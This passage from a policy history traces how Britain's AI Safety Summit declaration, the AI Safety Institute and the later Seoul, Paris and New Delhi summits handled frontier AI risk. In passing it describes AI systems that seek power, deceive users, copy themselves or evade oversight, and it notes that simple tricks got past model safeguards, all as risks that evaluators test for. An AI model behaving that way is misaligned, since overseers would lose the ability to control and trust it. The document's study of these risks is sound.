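| Developing countries | No mention | Nothing in the passages Bloomberg quoted | Help with building AI capacity and closing the digital divide |

The final declaration kept the claim that AI could do catastrophic harm, in slightly softer language. The word "dangerous" occurs four times in the passages of the draft that Bloomberg quoted but not in the final text. The draft also called misuse and problems of control "the most significant" of the frontier risks, whereas the final version says only that "substantial risks may arise" from them.

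The sentence about control changed most. The draft described AI systems that pursue power for themselves, while the final text describes systems that fail to do what people intended, which could just mean a badly designed product. The draft's idea clearly comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argued that an AI system could achieve almost any goal better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. It might therefore seek influence even though nobody had told it to.

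The same idea appears, in nearly the same words as the draft, in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that the UK government published on 25 October for the summit. The footnotes to its discussion of loss of control cite Bostrom's book, the extinction statement and a 2022 paper by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. This is unusually good evidence that the idea passed from the safety community's writings into the work of British officials and then into a draft international agreement, though it was dropped during negotiation.

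Other governments probably had the phrase removed from the declaration. British officials published it in their own paper on the day the declaration was finished, so they are unlikely to have changed their minds about it. But they also called the idea contested and said that the paper was not government policy, so they may not have fought hard to keep the phrase. Clifford declined to tell MPs what was said in the negotiations. The EU probably did not object, since Milligan and Deutsch report that it wanted the agreed approach to cover loss of control, in line with its own legislation.

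The Declaration does not contain the phrase "loss of control", but Britain used this plainer language where it needed nobody's agreement. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit Day 1 and 2 programme* lists a roundtable called "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". In the chair's statement, which it issued in its own name, the government wrote that participants had found the potential harms from loss of control "particularly pressing".

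People outside the safety community contributed to the discussion paper as well. The eight experts who commented on a draft included Christiano and Bengio, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and John McDermid, a specialist in the safety of engineered systems. In a section on bias, officials argued that a discriminatory model has an alignment problem too, because it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. They also cited critics who thought that talk of extinction distracted people from real harm.

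### What other governments added

Because Bloomberg published only extracts, it is impossible to prove that the passages on present harms and developing countries were added after 16 October. But they go well beyond what Britain had asked for in September. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed, and most of these countries had more to fear from being left out of AI than from building a dangerous model. They probably influenced the references to the United Nations' development goals and to policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building".

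Some phrases match particular governments' existing policies. The Declaration allows for "classifications and categorisations of risk", which suited the EU, whose AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. "Common principles and codes of conduct" was the language of the G7's work since its Hiroshima summit. "Pro-innovation" came from Britain's white paper. The text also refers five times to "existing fora" or "existing international fora", which suggests some governments did not want British summits to displace the bodies they already used.

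The signatories called present harms critically important and urgent, but the agenda for future work at the end of the Declaration is about frontier risk. Britain got most of what it wanted on this point. The text does not mention open-source models, the first of Clifford's three difficult subjects, presumably because nobody could find wording that all sides would accept.

### How far can shared vocabulary show influence?

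A phrase is good evidence of a group's influence when it is distinctive, the group used it first, and nobody else was likely to supply it. The draft's sentence about AI systems seeking influence meets these criteria, but "catastrophic", "misuse" and "safety testing" do not, because companies and security officials used them too. "Frontier" is ambiguous evidence because the companies were also promoting the term that summer. Clifford told MPs that President Biden's executive order had "a very similar vocabulary or taxonomy of risks", so the British and American governments already shared much of the Declaration's language.

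The safety community's influence is harder to establish in China's case. Clifford told the newsletter ChinaTalk that when he visited Beijing before the summit, the risks people there wanted to discuss were "extremely similar" to those in a post on an effective altruism forum. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI gave a presentation covering AI systems copying themselves without human help, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Clifford said he did not know how much of the resemblance was causal. Chinese researchers may have read the same papers as British researchers, or reached the same worries by studying the same models. If they had read the papers, the safety community influenced the Declaration through its publications as well as through Downing Street, and part of that influence did not depend on any British adviser.

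Governments may also have understood the safety researchers' terms differently. Safety researchers use "alignment" for a problem that many of them think could end in disaster, but a government could accept "alignment with human intent" while thinking of a chatbot that gives bad advice. The phrase is therefore evidence that the researchers' vocabulary had spread, but not that 28 governments shared their fears.

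### What the signatories promised

Clifford told MPs that the Declaration created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. The verbs are those of a communiqué: the signatories "recognise", "encourage" and "resolve". Five times they qualified what they might do with "where appropriate" or "as appropriate", most tellingly when they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. No country had to change a law, test a model or report on its progress. (The companies' promises on testing were in a separate agreement.)

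They did agree to meet again and on a description of the risks, which Clifford called the first shared statement of what frontier AI is. South Korea was to host a summit in about six months, and France another about six months after that. Clifford said both countries had agreed to host on the understanding that these would be safety summits, although the later meetings drifted away from safety.

The third result was a review of the science. Ministers from all 28 countries, including China, agreed to it on the summit's second day. Britain had proposed it in a document that accompanied the October draft. It was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research for governments. A panel of experts nominated by the participating countries would assess existing research on AI safety, but would not do new research or recommend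 policies. Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair it.

### The review and its later editions

Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, the International AI Safety Report, came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Two shorter updates had followed by late November 2025. The second update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), counted at least 12 companies with published frameworks for managing frontier risk, more than double the number at the start of that year. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), appeared in February 2026. Its secretariat had nine people from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Bengio's institute, Mila, so Britain was still supplying most of its staff more than two years after Bletchley.

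The contributors came from well beyond the safety community. GovAI's Ben Garfinkel helped to write the 2025 edition, but Narayanan and two Princeton colleagues also contributed, according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. The economist Daron Acemoglu was a senior adviser in 2026. Clifford had told MPs that Britain wanted countries to nominate people without big commercial interests, but the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* lists the chief technology officer of Sony as Japan's member.

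The review has had less effect on the summits than its founders intended. In the lecture slides *2025 AI Safety Report*, New Zealand computer scientist Knott (2025) notes that it was supposed to inform the discussion in Paris and adds, "that didn't happen!"

A similar report might well have existed without Bletchley. Clifford told MPs that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had also called for a body modelled on the IPCC, and the United Nations had recently set up a high-level group on AI. A minister could also have commissioned a report without holding a summit. In a statement reprinted in DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, Donelan said she had "commissioned Professor Bengio" herself.

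The review would probably have come later, though, and in another form. Clifford said he had doubted that the United Nations could work fast enough. In October 2024, five months after the interim report, the Carnegie Endowment described a UN scientific panel as still being planned and as building on the British-funded original. A report commissioned by Britain alone would have had no experts nominated by China or Kenya, and other governments could have ignored it more easily. The choice of Bengio as chairman also depended on earlier decisions in London. Mian told MPs that the government had got to know him through the taskforce's advisory board, which Hogarth had assembled. The safety community's influence is easier to trace in the review than in the Declaration because it came through an appointment.

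### Did the wording matter?

*The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start* (Meyer, 2023) came out on the same day as the Declaration. The first half of that verdict has held up well, as the Declaration changed no law. Jordan Schneider told Clifford in a ChinaTalk interview that Bletchley had been "an easy case", because it isn't hard to get people to say that a new technology is important. Clifford thought this was fair and said the organisers had always expected the global part of the agreement to be thin.

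He defended the text by pointing to its timing. In late 2023, he said, China felt far behind in AI and was willing to talk, but a few months later its industry had recovered some confidence. He doubted that even such a thin text would have been possible by May 2024, and he hoped that having something in writing would help in more difficult periods. Few other people had negotiated with both sides. If he was right, Britain's speed mattered more than the exact wording it secured.

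People continued to use the Declaration after it was signed. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) started from the fact that both countries had signed it. New Zealand joined in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. Neither example shows that a government behaved differently because of the Declaration. Siddiqui and colleagues also cited joint UN resolutions and an agreement to limit AI in the control of nuclear weapons, so they could have started from those instead.

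Even sympathetic readers have credited the Declaration with more than it contains. Soon after the summit, the Carnegie Endowment praised a "major diplomatic achievement" and wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed a joint commitment on testing models before release. Those four countries had signed only the Declaration, which says that developers are responsible for the safety of their systems, including through testing, but does not commit any government to testing.

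## How did a taskforce for building British AI become a safety institute?

By the time ministers agreed the Declaration, Britain already had a taskforce that could test AI models. The government paid for it from £100 million announced in April 2023 mainly to help the country build and use AI. The taskforce is the best test of the AI safety community's influence in Britain because its mission and staff changed between April and November, while the prime minister and the budget stayed the same. If the new staff caused the change in mission, they should have arrived before it.

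### What ministers announced in April

Ministers first mentioned the taskforce in March, in an update to their foreign and defence strategy, so the pause letter at the end of that month is unlikely to have prompted it. They explained its purpose on 24 April in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. The taskforce would give Britain "sovereign" capabilities in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and encourage their use across the economy. It would spend the initial £100 million on infrastructure for these models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. It would also help direct about £900 million that the government had already promised for computing. Sunak talked about growth, better-paid jobs, healthcare and security.

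The government also promised to work on safety, largely so that businesses and the public would trust the technology enough to use it. Donelan went further, saying that "the greatest capability we can develop" lay in making these systems safe and reliable, and that the taskforce would prioritise this. Clifford was advising her and Sunak on the taskforce, and Rajkumar had probably joined her department by then, so either may have suggested the line. But a minister who only wanted to reassure firms that were nervous about buying AI could also have said it.

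Not everyone in the safety community saw the plan as a victory. The next day, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, Pieters (2023) wrote that the main motive appeared to be speeding up economic growth. Forum users would have been quick to notice a win for AI safety, so the post is fair evidence that the April plan didn't look like one.

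### How the mission changed

Safety became more prominent on 18 June, when the government named Hogarth as chair. It said safety research ahead of the summit would be a "key focus" in the coming months, though it still promised to build up British capabilities. Ministers, who could appoint him directly, offered him the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. The department kept control of the money, and its most senior civil servant had to account for it.

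Hogarth told a House of Lords committee on 12 September that his orders on taking the job were to build a research team quickly, so that the government could work out suitable guardrails for the technology (Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023). Sunak had therefore settled the direction before Hogarth hired anyone. Hogarth had an interest in presenting his priorities as the prime minister's, but the June announcement supports his account.

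He seems to have had more say over what to do first. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, asked whether the taskforce existed to reduce risks rather than to create opportunities for Britain. "Not at all," he replied. "It is a sequencing challenge." He said he and his colleagues had chosen to start with national security because experts were briefing them about growing cyber and biological risks. The opportunities would follow once the government had these risks under control. He had also learned from start-ups that people who try to do everything at once tend to get nothing done.

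Cost was another reason not to build a British model. In TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), Hogarth said that companies were spending $100 million on a single training run, which Britain could not match, whereas safety research was much cheaper. A chairman with no fear of superintelligence might also have decided against building a model. But cost doesn't explain why the money went to safety rather than to AI adoption or smaller models. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that publishes open models, told the same Lords hearing that France had just put €40 million into open-source development. His firm stood to gain from such a policy, but the French government was in fact spending a similar sum on building AI.

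The taskforce took its new name on 7 September, when Hogarth announced it in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023). He described the mission as building a team to evaluate risk and didn't mention British capabilities. Twelve days later Viscount Camrose told Parliament that the taskforce would study safety, strengthen British AI and develop uses for it in the public sector (UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023)). Neither man said who had chosen the name. They may have disagreed about the mission or just been addressing different audiences, since Hogarth was recruiting researchers and Camrose was answering to legislators who had heard about public services in April.

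Little else is public about the argument inside government. The best clue came from Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who appeared beside Hogarth in the Lords. He had chaired a group for the department that collected ideas for the taskforce. Its members suggested, for example, working closely with government call centre staff, and proposed nothing on defence. Lawrence supported the taskforce but wondered why its security work wasn't in the Ministry of Defence. He also warned that a central team of experts absorbs new technology quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation. At least some officials had been preparing for a taskforce that would help public services use AI.

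In the autumn, Sunak and Donelan turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. They "took the call to double down on the bet" they had made on it, Hogarth (2024) wrote in *Third progress report*. The policy paper that Donelan presented to Parliament in November split the taskforce's original mission. The institute took over safety research and testing, along with the taskforce's chairman and advisory board, while the work on British capabilities and public services stayed in the department "as policy functions". The UK government also promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

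The two other aims survived but became less prominent. Hogarth reported no public-service pilots in either of his autumn updates, although the government had promised the first ones by late October. The computing programme went ahead. The taskforce helped to set up a supercomputer in Bristol, and the institute then received priority access to it. A later government tried again to build national capability through a separate Sovereign AI Unit. Westgarth, a frustrated insider who spent part of a year on that unit's early work, recalls in *Accurate Maps, Wrong Country* seeing brilliant proposals "ground to dust" by the system. The safety team, by contrast, had the prime minister's backing.

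### Who joined, and from where

The team's growth appears in Hogarth's evidence to the Lords and in four progress reports, including the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023) and AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). (AISI is the institute's abbreviation.)

| Date | Researchers | Combined years of frontier AI experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 | – |
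| September 2023 | 10 | Over 50 | 6 named |
| October 2023 | Not stated | 150 | 11 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 | Over 20 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not stated | Not stated |

Combined years of experience can make a research team look larger than it is, because one professor can add more than a decade to the total. The total tripled in seven weeks that autumn, but the number of researchers cannot have tripled unless many soon left, since it would have risen from ten to thirty and Hogarth counted only 23 in February. Yarin Gal, the first research director, also kept his post at Oxford. Growth then slowed. Krueger returned to academic work and advocacy after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI's social harms whom Hogarth had announced in October, was no longer a research director by February.

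Some of the first recruits came from Microsoft and DeepMind. Others had worked at AI safety organisations: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. Of the 11 partners in October, four clearly belonged to the safety community: Redwood, the Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research and ARC Evals, the testing arm of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The others included the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and Faculty, a London AI company.

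The safety groups mattered most for tests of loss of control. ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Apollo studied whether models deceive their users. GCHQ and the biosecurity specialists could have advised the government on hacking and pathogens, but it is hard to see who besides the safety groups could have supplied experience in 2023 of testing whether a model might escape its makers' control.

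### Pay and hiring rules

Hogarth told the Lords that he was spending mainly on researchers, and that companies were offering them ten times as much to stay. Harding replied that £100 million "does buy you quite a lot of them". Hogarth hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of 2024, and even 60 people on £135,000 each would have cost only about £8 million a year in salaries.

That was roughly the top of the institute's pay scale. In late 2023 it advertised jobs at £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. Central pay bands allowed a salary of only £54,710 for one of these posts, so officials added an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290.

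Officials also found ways around the hiring rules. Civil service posts normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, but AISI advertised one early post, lasting 12 to 24 months, as "Temporary (not fair and open)". The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how such exceptions grew. In 2024 the institute told the Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, that leading AI researchers expected to start work about a week after applying. The Commission devised "Class Approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people to specified types of role if it interviewed them thoroughly and reported on what it did. The Commission later expanded the scheme and extended it to other organisations. The scheme came too late to account for the first ten hires, but it helps explain how the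 team kept growing.

According to AISI's *Careers*, the institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, while its other staff must meet the usual civil service rules. But some security clearances normally require ten years' residence in Britain, so a foreign expert may be unable to discuss the most secret findings. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that hiding applicants' names to prevent bias can also make it harder for recruiters to recognise people with rare technical skills.

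These exceptions made personal networks more important, because an organisation that hires quickly and without open competition tends to find people through its existing staff. The early staff knew the safety community best. Using their contacts sped up recruitment, but it also gave some support to critics' complaint that a small circle was choosing its own members.

### Could the government have hired such a team without them?

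Hogarth gave different accounts of how hard recruitment was. He told TIME, in a profile updated on 7 September, that lower pay had not put off many formidable researchers, because "a community of researchers who've been waiting" wanted this kind of public service. On 12 September he told members of the House of Lords that hiring was "a real challenge", and in October he called it the hardest part of building the taskforce. Perhaps he recruited a few dedicated people easily and then had to persuade others.

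The community certainly helped to persuade them. Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's October report that, on a trip to California, he learned AI researchers had been "telling their network to join" and using their goodwill with company bosses to promote the taskforce. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, listed more than 20 of the institute's vacancies. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, but seven months later Hogarth announced that Irving was coming. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the first recruits were so good that others found it easier to follow.

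Many of these people gave up a lot of money. Irving, who has since moved to an advisory role, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he joined partly because governments had a huge part to play in coordination between AI developers and society. Hogarth worked unpaid and sold his shares in Anthropic, a sale he called "expensive". By May 2026, Anthropic was heading for a valuation more than 200 times that of early 2023, according to figures in The Star.

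People also accept lower pay for reasons other than a belief in catastrophic risk. A recruitment consultant told The Stack that more and more technology workers wanted to use their skills to help others, and that a security clearance could raise their later earnings. For most academics the job wasn't a pay cut, since £135,000 is more than most British professors earn. Two of the three research directors in February 2024, Gal and the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, came from Oxford.

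Without the safety community's networks, the government could probably still have hired 30 able people by the middle of 2024 from universities, security agencies and ordinary technology firms. It is much less likely that it could have found ten people with frontier experience in 11 weeks, or that many of them would already have known how to test a model for dangerous abilities. As the November policy paper acknowledged, few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and most of that work happened inside the companies that built them. The networks therefore helped the government assemble the team sooner, probably by several months, and gave it skills that a more conventional team would have had to learn.

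### Founding the institute and shaping it

In its first year the institute tested models in several ways, according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. Automated tests of hundreds of questions gave a quick measure of a model's abilities. Specialists in particular threats then probed the model in detail. In "human uplift" studies, which work like drug trials, researchers gave ordinary users, such as novices or computer science students, a potentially harmful task and measured whether AI helped them complete it.

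The institute published its first results in May 2024, from tests of publicly available models. Staff found that some models could supply knowledge useful for both good and harmful purposes, and that even basic tricks got round their safeguards. They also released Inspect, a free software library for testing models, which other governments and some leading developers were using by November. This adoption is better evidence of the institute's competence than its praise for its own work, because companies didn't have to use the software.

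The taskforce's researchers could not have caused the June change, because Hogarth had no research team yet. The team existed by the time Sunak announced a permanent institute on 26 October, and its early work may have encouraged him, but its demonstrations at Bletchley came six days later, too late to influence that decision. Clifford attributed much of what happened in 2023 to Sunak's belief that Britain had limited time to act. Advisers in Downing Street and Donelan's office may have given him that belief, but the researchers who later ran the tests had little to do with it.

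Staff had much more influence over what the institute became. Officials without their background could have written tests for cyberattacks, but would probably have paid less attention to whether models deceive people, copy themselves or help to build more powerful successors. The institute tested for all of these from early 2024. Irving's research on safety cases is another example of staff influence, because nothing in the April plan suggested it.

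Ministers still set limits that the staff could not change, such as the institute's lack of legal powers and its dependence on voluntary access to models. Hogarth steered the early work towards cyber and biological risks, although he had warned in the Financial Times about superintelligence. Career officials who knew how to set up a new public body quickly, whatever its purpose, also did much of the building. Ollie Ilott directed the taskforce, and Nate Burnikell, who had worked on Covid and on housing Ukrainian refugees, was its head of safety, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*.

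The institute's competence also depended on money. TIME reported in January 2025 that its budget was about ten times that of its American counterpart. Ministers committed its first £100 million in April 2023, when the case for the spending was mainly economic growth. They might well have offered much less for a body that only studied catastrophic risk.

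## Why did the later summits move away from frontier risk?

British ministers could protect an institute they paid for, but they had much less control over the summits once other countries became hosts. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and 87 endorsed its Indian successor in 2026. Severe risk became more prominent at the second summit but disappeared from the joint statements after that.

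### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its title no longer included the word "safety". According to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, the hosts still planned to discuss what the most advanced models might be able to do, but added innovation and sharing the benefits of AI more equally to the agenda.

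On the first day of the Seoul summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that contained little about severe risk. A day later, ministers of 27 countries and the EU issued a stronger text. Both appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers recognised that models could pose "severe risks" by helping people to make chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised such risks from models that "evade human oversight" by getting round safeguards, by deceiving people, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation".

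That last phrase was ARC Evals' name for one of the abilities it tested for. At Bletchley, negotiators had dropped a sentence about AI systems that seek influence. Six months later, ministers from countries including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed something close to it, in more technical language. China attended the ministerial meeting but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Its absence from the statement may have made the stronger wording easier to agree, but the signatories had also had six more months to get used to the subject.

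The ministers also planned to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as a first. Safety researchers had a recognised place in the process too, because the ministers took note of Yoshua Bengio's interim report and resolved to support later ones.

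### What the companies promised, and what they did

In Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are more specific than anything governments signed at any of the summits. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework would set thresholds at which the company considered a severe risk intolerable, explain how the company would keep its models below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard was good enough, according to AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reported that Bengio thought regulation would have to back up these promises.

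The signatories came from more countries than the nine developers at Bletchley had. They included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies had joined by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 signatories. (METR is the later name of ARC Evals.)

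Ten of those 12 came from the original 16 companies. Of the other six, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists nothing from Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu or the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute. The Chinese companies that signed later, 01.AI and MiniMax, had not published frameworks either. Mistral's absence was awkward for France, because the deadline was France's own summit and Mistral is its best-known AI developer.

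Not all 12 frameworks resulted from the Seoul summit, because Anthropic and some other companies had published theirs before it. But Bengio's team found that the number more than doubled in 2025, the year of the deadline. Naver and the Emirati company G42 had not been among the developers at Bletchley, and the Seoul summit is probably why they wrote frameworks.

The companies' safety frameworks were poor. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found shortly after the deadline that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully met the promise, though this is a demanding standard because a single omission counts as failure. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all 12 documents in more detail and gave a median score of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 54 per cent. Many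 commitments were so vague that an outsider could not tell whether a company had kept them.

### A network changes its name

The leaders in Seoul had also wanted to connect the public institutes that study AI safety. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched a network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They aimed to "advance AI safety" and help governments understand the risks of advanced systems, according to their mission statement, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They planned to share research, test models jointly, agree on how to interpret the results, and involve countries at all levels of development.

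A year later the members dropped "safety" from the group's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The announcement discusses trust, adoption and jobs, and uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name. The network was following its two most important members, Britain and the United States, which had already removed the word from the names of their own institutes.

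The network still had all ten of its members, however, when it met in Seoul in 2026 alongside a machine-learning conference. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they had finished their first joint guidance, which advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, and getting a model to show its full abilities. They planned to work on AI agents next. The guidance applies both to testing whether a model can help build a weapon and to testing whether a bank's chatbot works well. The network continued the technical work that safety researchers had wanted, though preventing harm was no longer the main stated purpose of that work.

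### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and chaired it with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. The final statement's priorities were wider access to AI, openness and trust, innovation without excessive market concentration, good jobs, environmental sustainability, and international cooperation. Participants also discussed AI's energy use for the first time at one of these summits. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, including China, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives a later count of 61 countries.

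In one short paragraph on safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. They promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. They wrote nothing about catastrophic harm, loss of control or tests of dangerous abilities. They also did not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then, or mention Bengio's newly published report. The main new initiative was a platform for AI in the public interest, and the signatories asked companies for no further promises on safety.

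A working group had spent seven months preparing the discussion of governance. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describe it in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* as a group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. They took a "broad lens" that covered technical standards, ethics guidelines and public policy as well as safety frameworks. Frontier risk was therefore a small part of what the French and Indian organisers were considering from at least the summer of 2024.

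The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, as ThePrint and others reported. The British government said that it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. The closest thing to an American explanation is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain was therefore objecting that the text did too little about danger, which Vance thought governments already worried about too much. Britain's stated reason fits its policy since 2023, but refusing also kept it close to a new American administration, and ministers would have had little wish to give that as their reason.

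### New Delhi, February 2026

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the first in the series held in a developing country. Bhatt (2026) writes in *From Safety to Impact* that the focus had by then shifted decisively towards "diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes". India organised the event around seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to computing. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) sums up the host's aims as "People, Planet and Progress".

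The United States and Britain both signed this time, as did China and Russia. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) contains neither "risk" nor "safety", but it contains "voluntary" ten times. In a passage on secure and trusted AI, the signatories agreed that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects" and recognised the value of industry-led measures. The same wording appears in a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), so nobody weakened the passage at the summit itself.

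India also obtained promises from thirteen companies, which endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, according to *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Indian think tank CPPR. Despite the name, these commitments concern data on how people use AI and tests of how well models work in different languages (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026). Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had discussed "existential threats" with Sunak in 2023, all came to New Delhi. Investment announced around the event totalled $200 billion according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and $250 billion according to CPPR. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention Bengio's second full report.

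### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The organisers' two priorities are using AI for prosperity and encouraging "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, will help shape the programme. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says the plan is meant to leave room for new developments, so frontier risk could return to the agenda.

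In July 2026, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for the 2027 Geneva summit, stressed threats other than frontier risk. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, and wanted the summit to look at how developing countries could take part in AI. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The gap between summits is also growing, from six months between Bletchley and Seoul to 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva.

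### The four texts side by side

The table uses the Seoul ministers' statement, since it goes further than the leaders' declaration.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks", with chemical and biological weapons named | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Models that deceive people, copy themselves or evade oversight | Nothing | Nothing |
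| Thresholds | Nothing | Governments to prepare proposals before Paris | Only a reference to earlier voluntary commitments | Nothing |
| Testing | Developers responsible, including through safety tests | Shared guidelines and outside evaluation | Nothing on testing models for danger | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Development and access | Help with AI capacity and the digital divide | A full section on inclusivity | First of the listed priorities | The main subject |

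Governments agreed to more on frontier risk in Seoul than they had at Bletchley, and then to almost nothing in Paris nine months later. A good explanation has to account for this sudden drop rather than a steady decline.

### Which explanation fits?

Hosts write the agenda, which best explains when the summits moved away from frontier risk. Britain chaired the first summit and co-chaired the second, and frontier risk disappeared at the first summit Britain did not help to run. France had, according to Clifford, agreed to hold a safety summit, but Britain could not enforce the agreement. The Indian draft also suggests that hosts control the agenda, because the passage on security was settled before most delegates arrived.

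If the host determines a summit's agenda, then Bletchley's subject depended on who was advising the British host, and its effect on the series was bound to fade once leaders with other advisers took over. France and India got attention and investment from summits on other subjects, which supports the view that Britain's national interests did not require Sunak to choose frontier risk. The comparison is imperfect because later hosts wanted to distinguish themselves from Bletchley, much as Britain had wanted to distinguish itself from the G7, and some may have been reacting against Bletchley's narrow agenda.

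The change of government in Washington came too late to explain the Paris agenda. Donald Trump took office three weeks before that summit, and the working group had already been meeting for months. His administration explains why the United States refused to sign, and probably why the network of institutes changed its name. It may also help to explain the New Delhi declaration's approving reference to "industry-led voluntary measures", since the United States was willing to endorse that declaration. A different administration might have argued for a stronger paragraph on safety in Paris, but it could not have made France hold a different summit. In 2023, by contrast, Sunak was dealing with an American government that was already drafting similar rules, so it deserves some of the credit for what Bletchley achieved.

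The timing also counts against rivalry with China as an explanation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed American competitors, and this probably made governments less willing to talk about restraint, but the French plans were already well advanced. China signed three of the four texts, but not the one with the strongest language on severe risk. Bletchley was the only summit to produce a text that referred to catastrophic harm and had China's signature. If Clifford was right that China was only briefly willing to talk, a slower British government would have missed the chance, and the people who hurried Sunak along helped secure an agreement that would not have come later.

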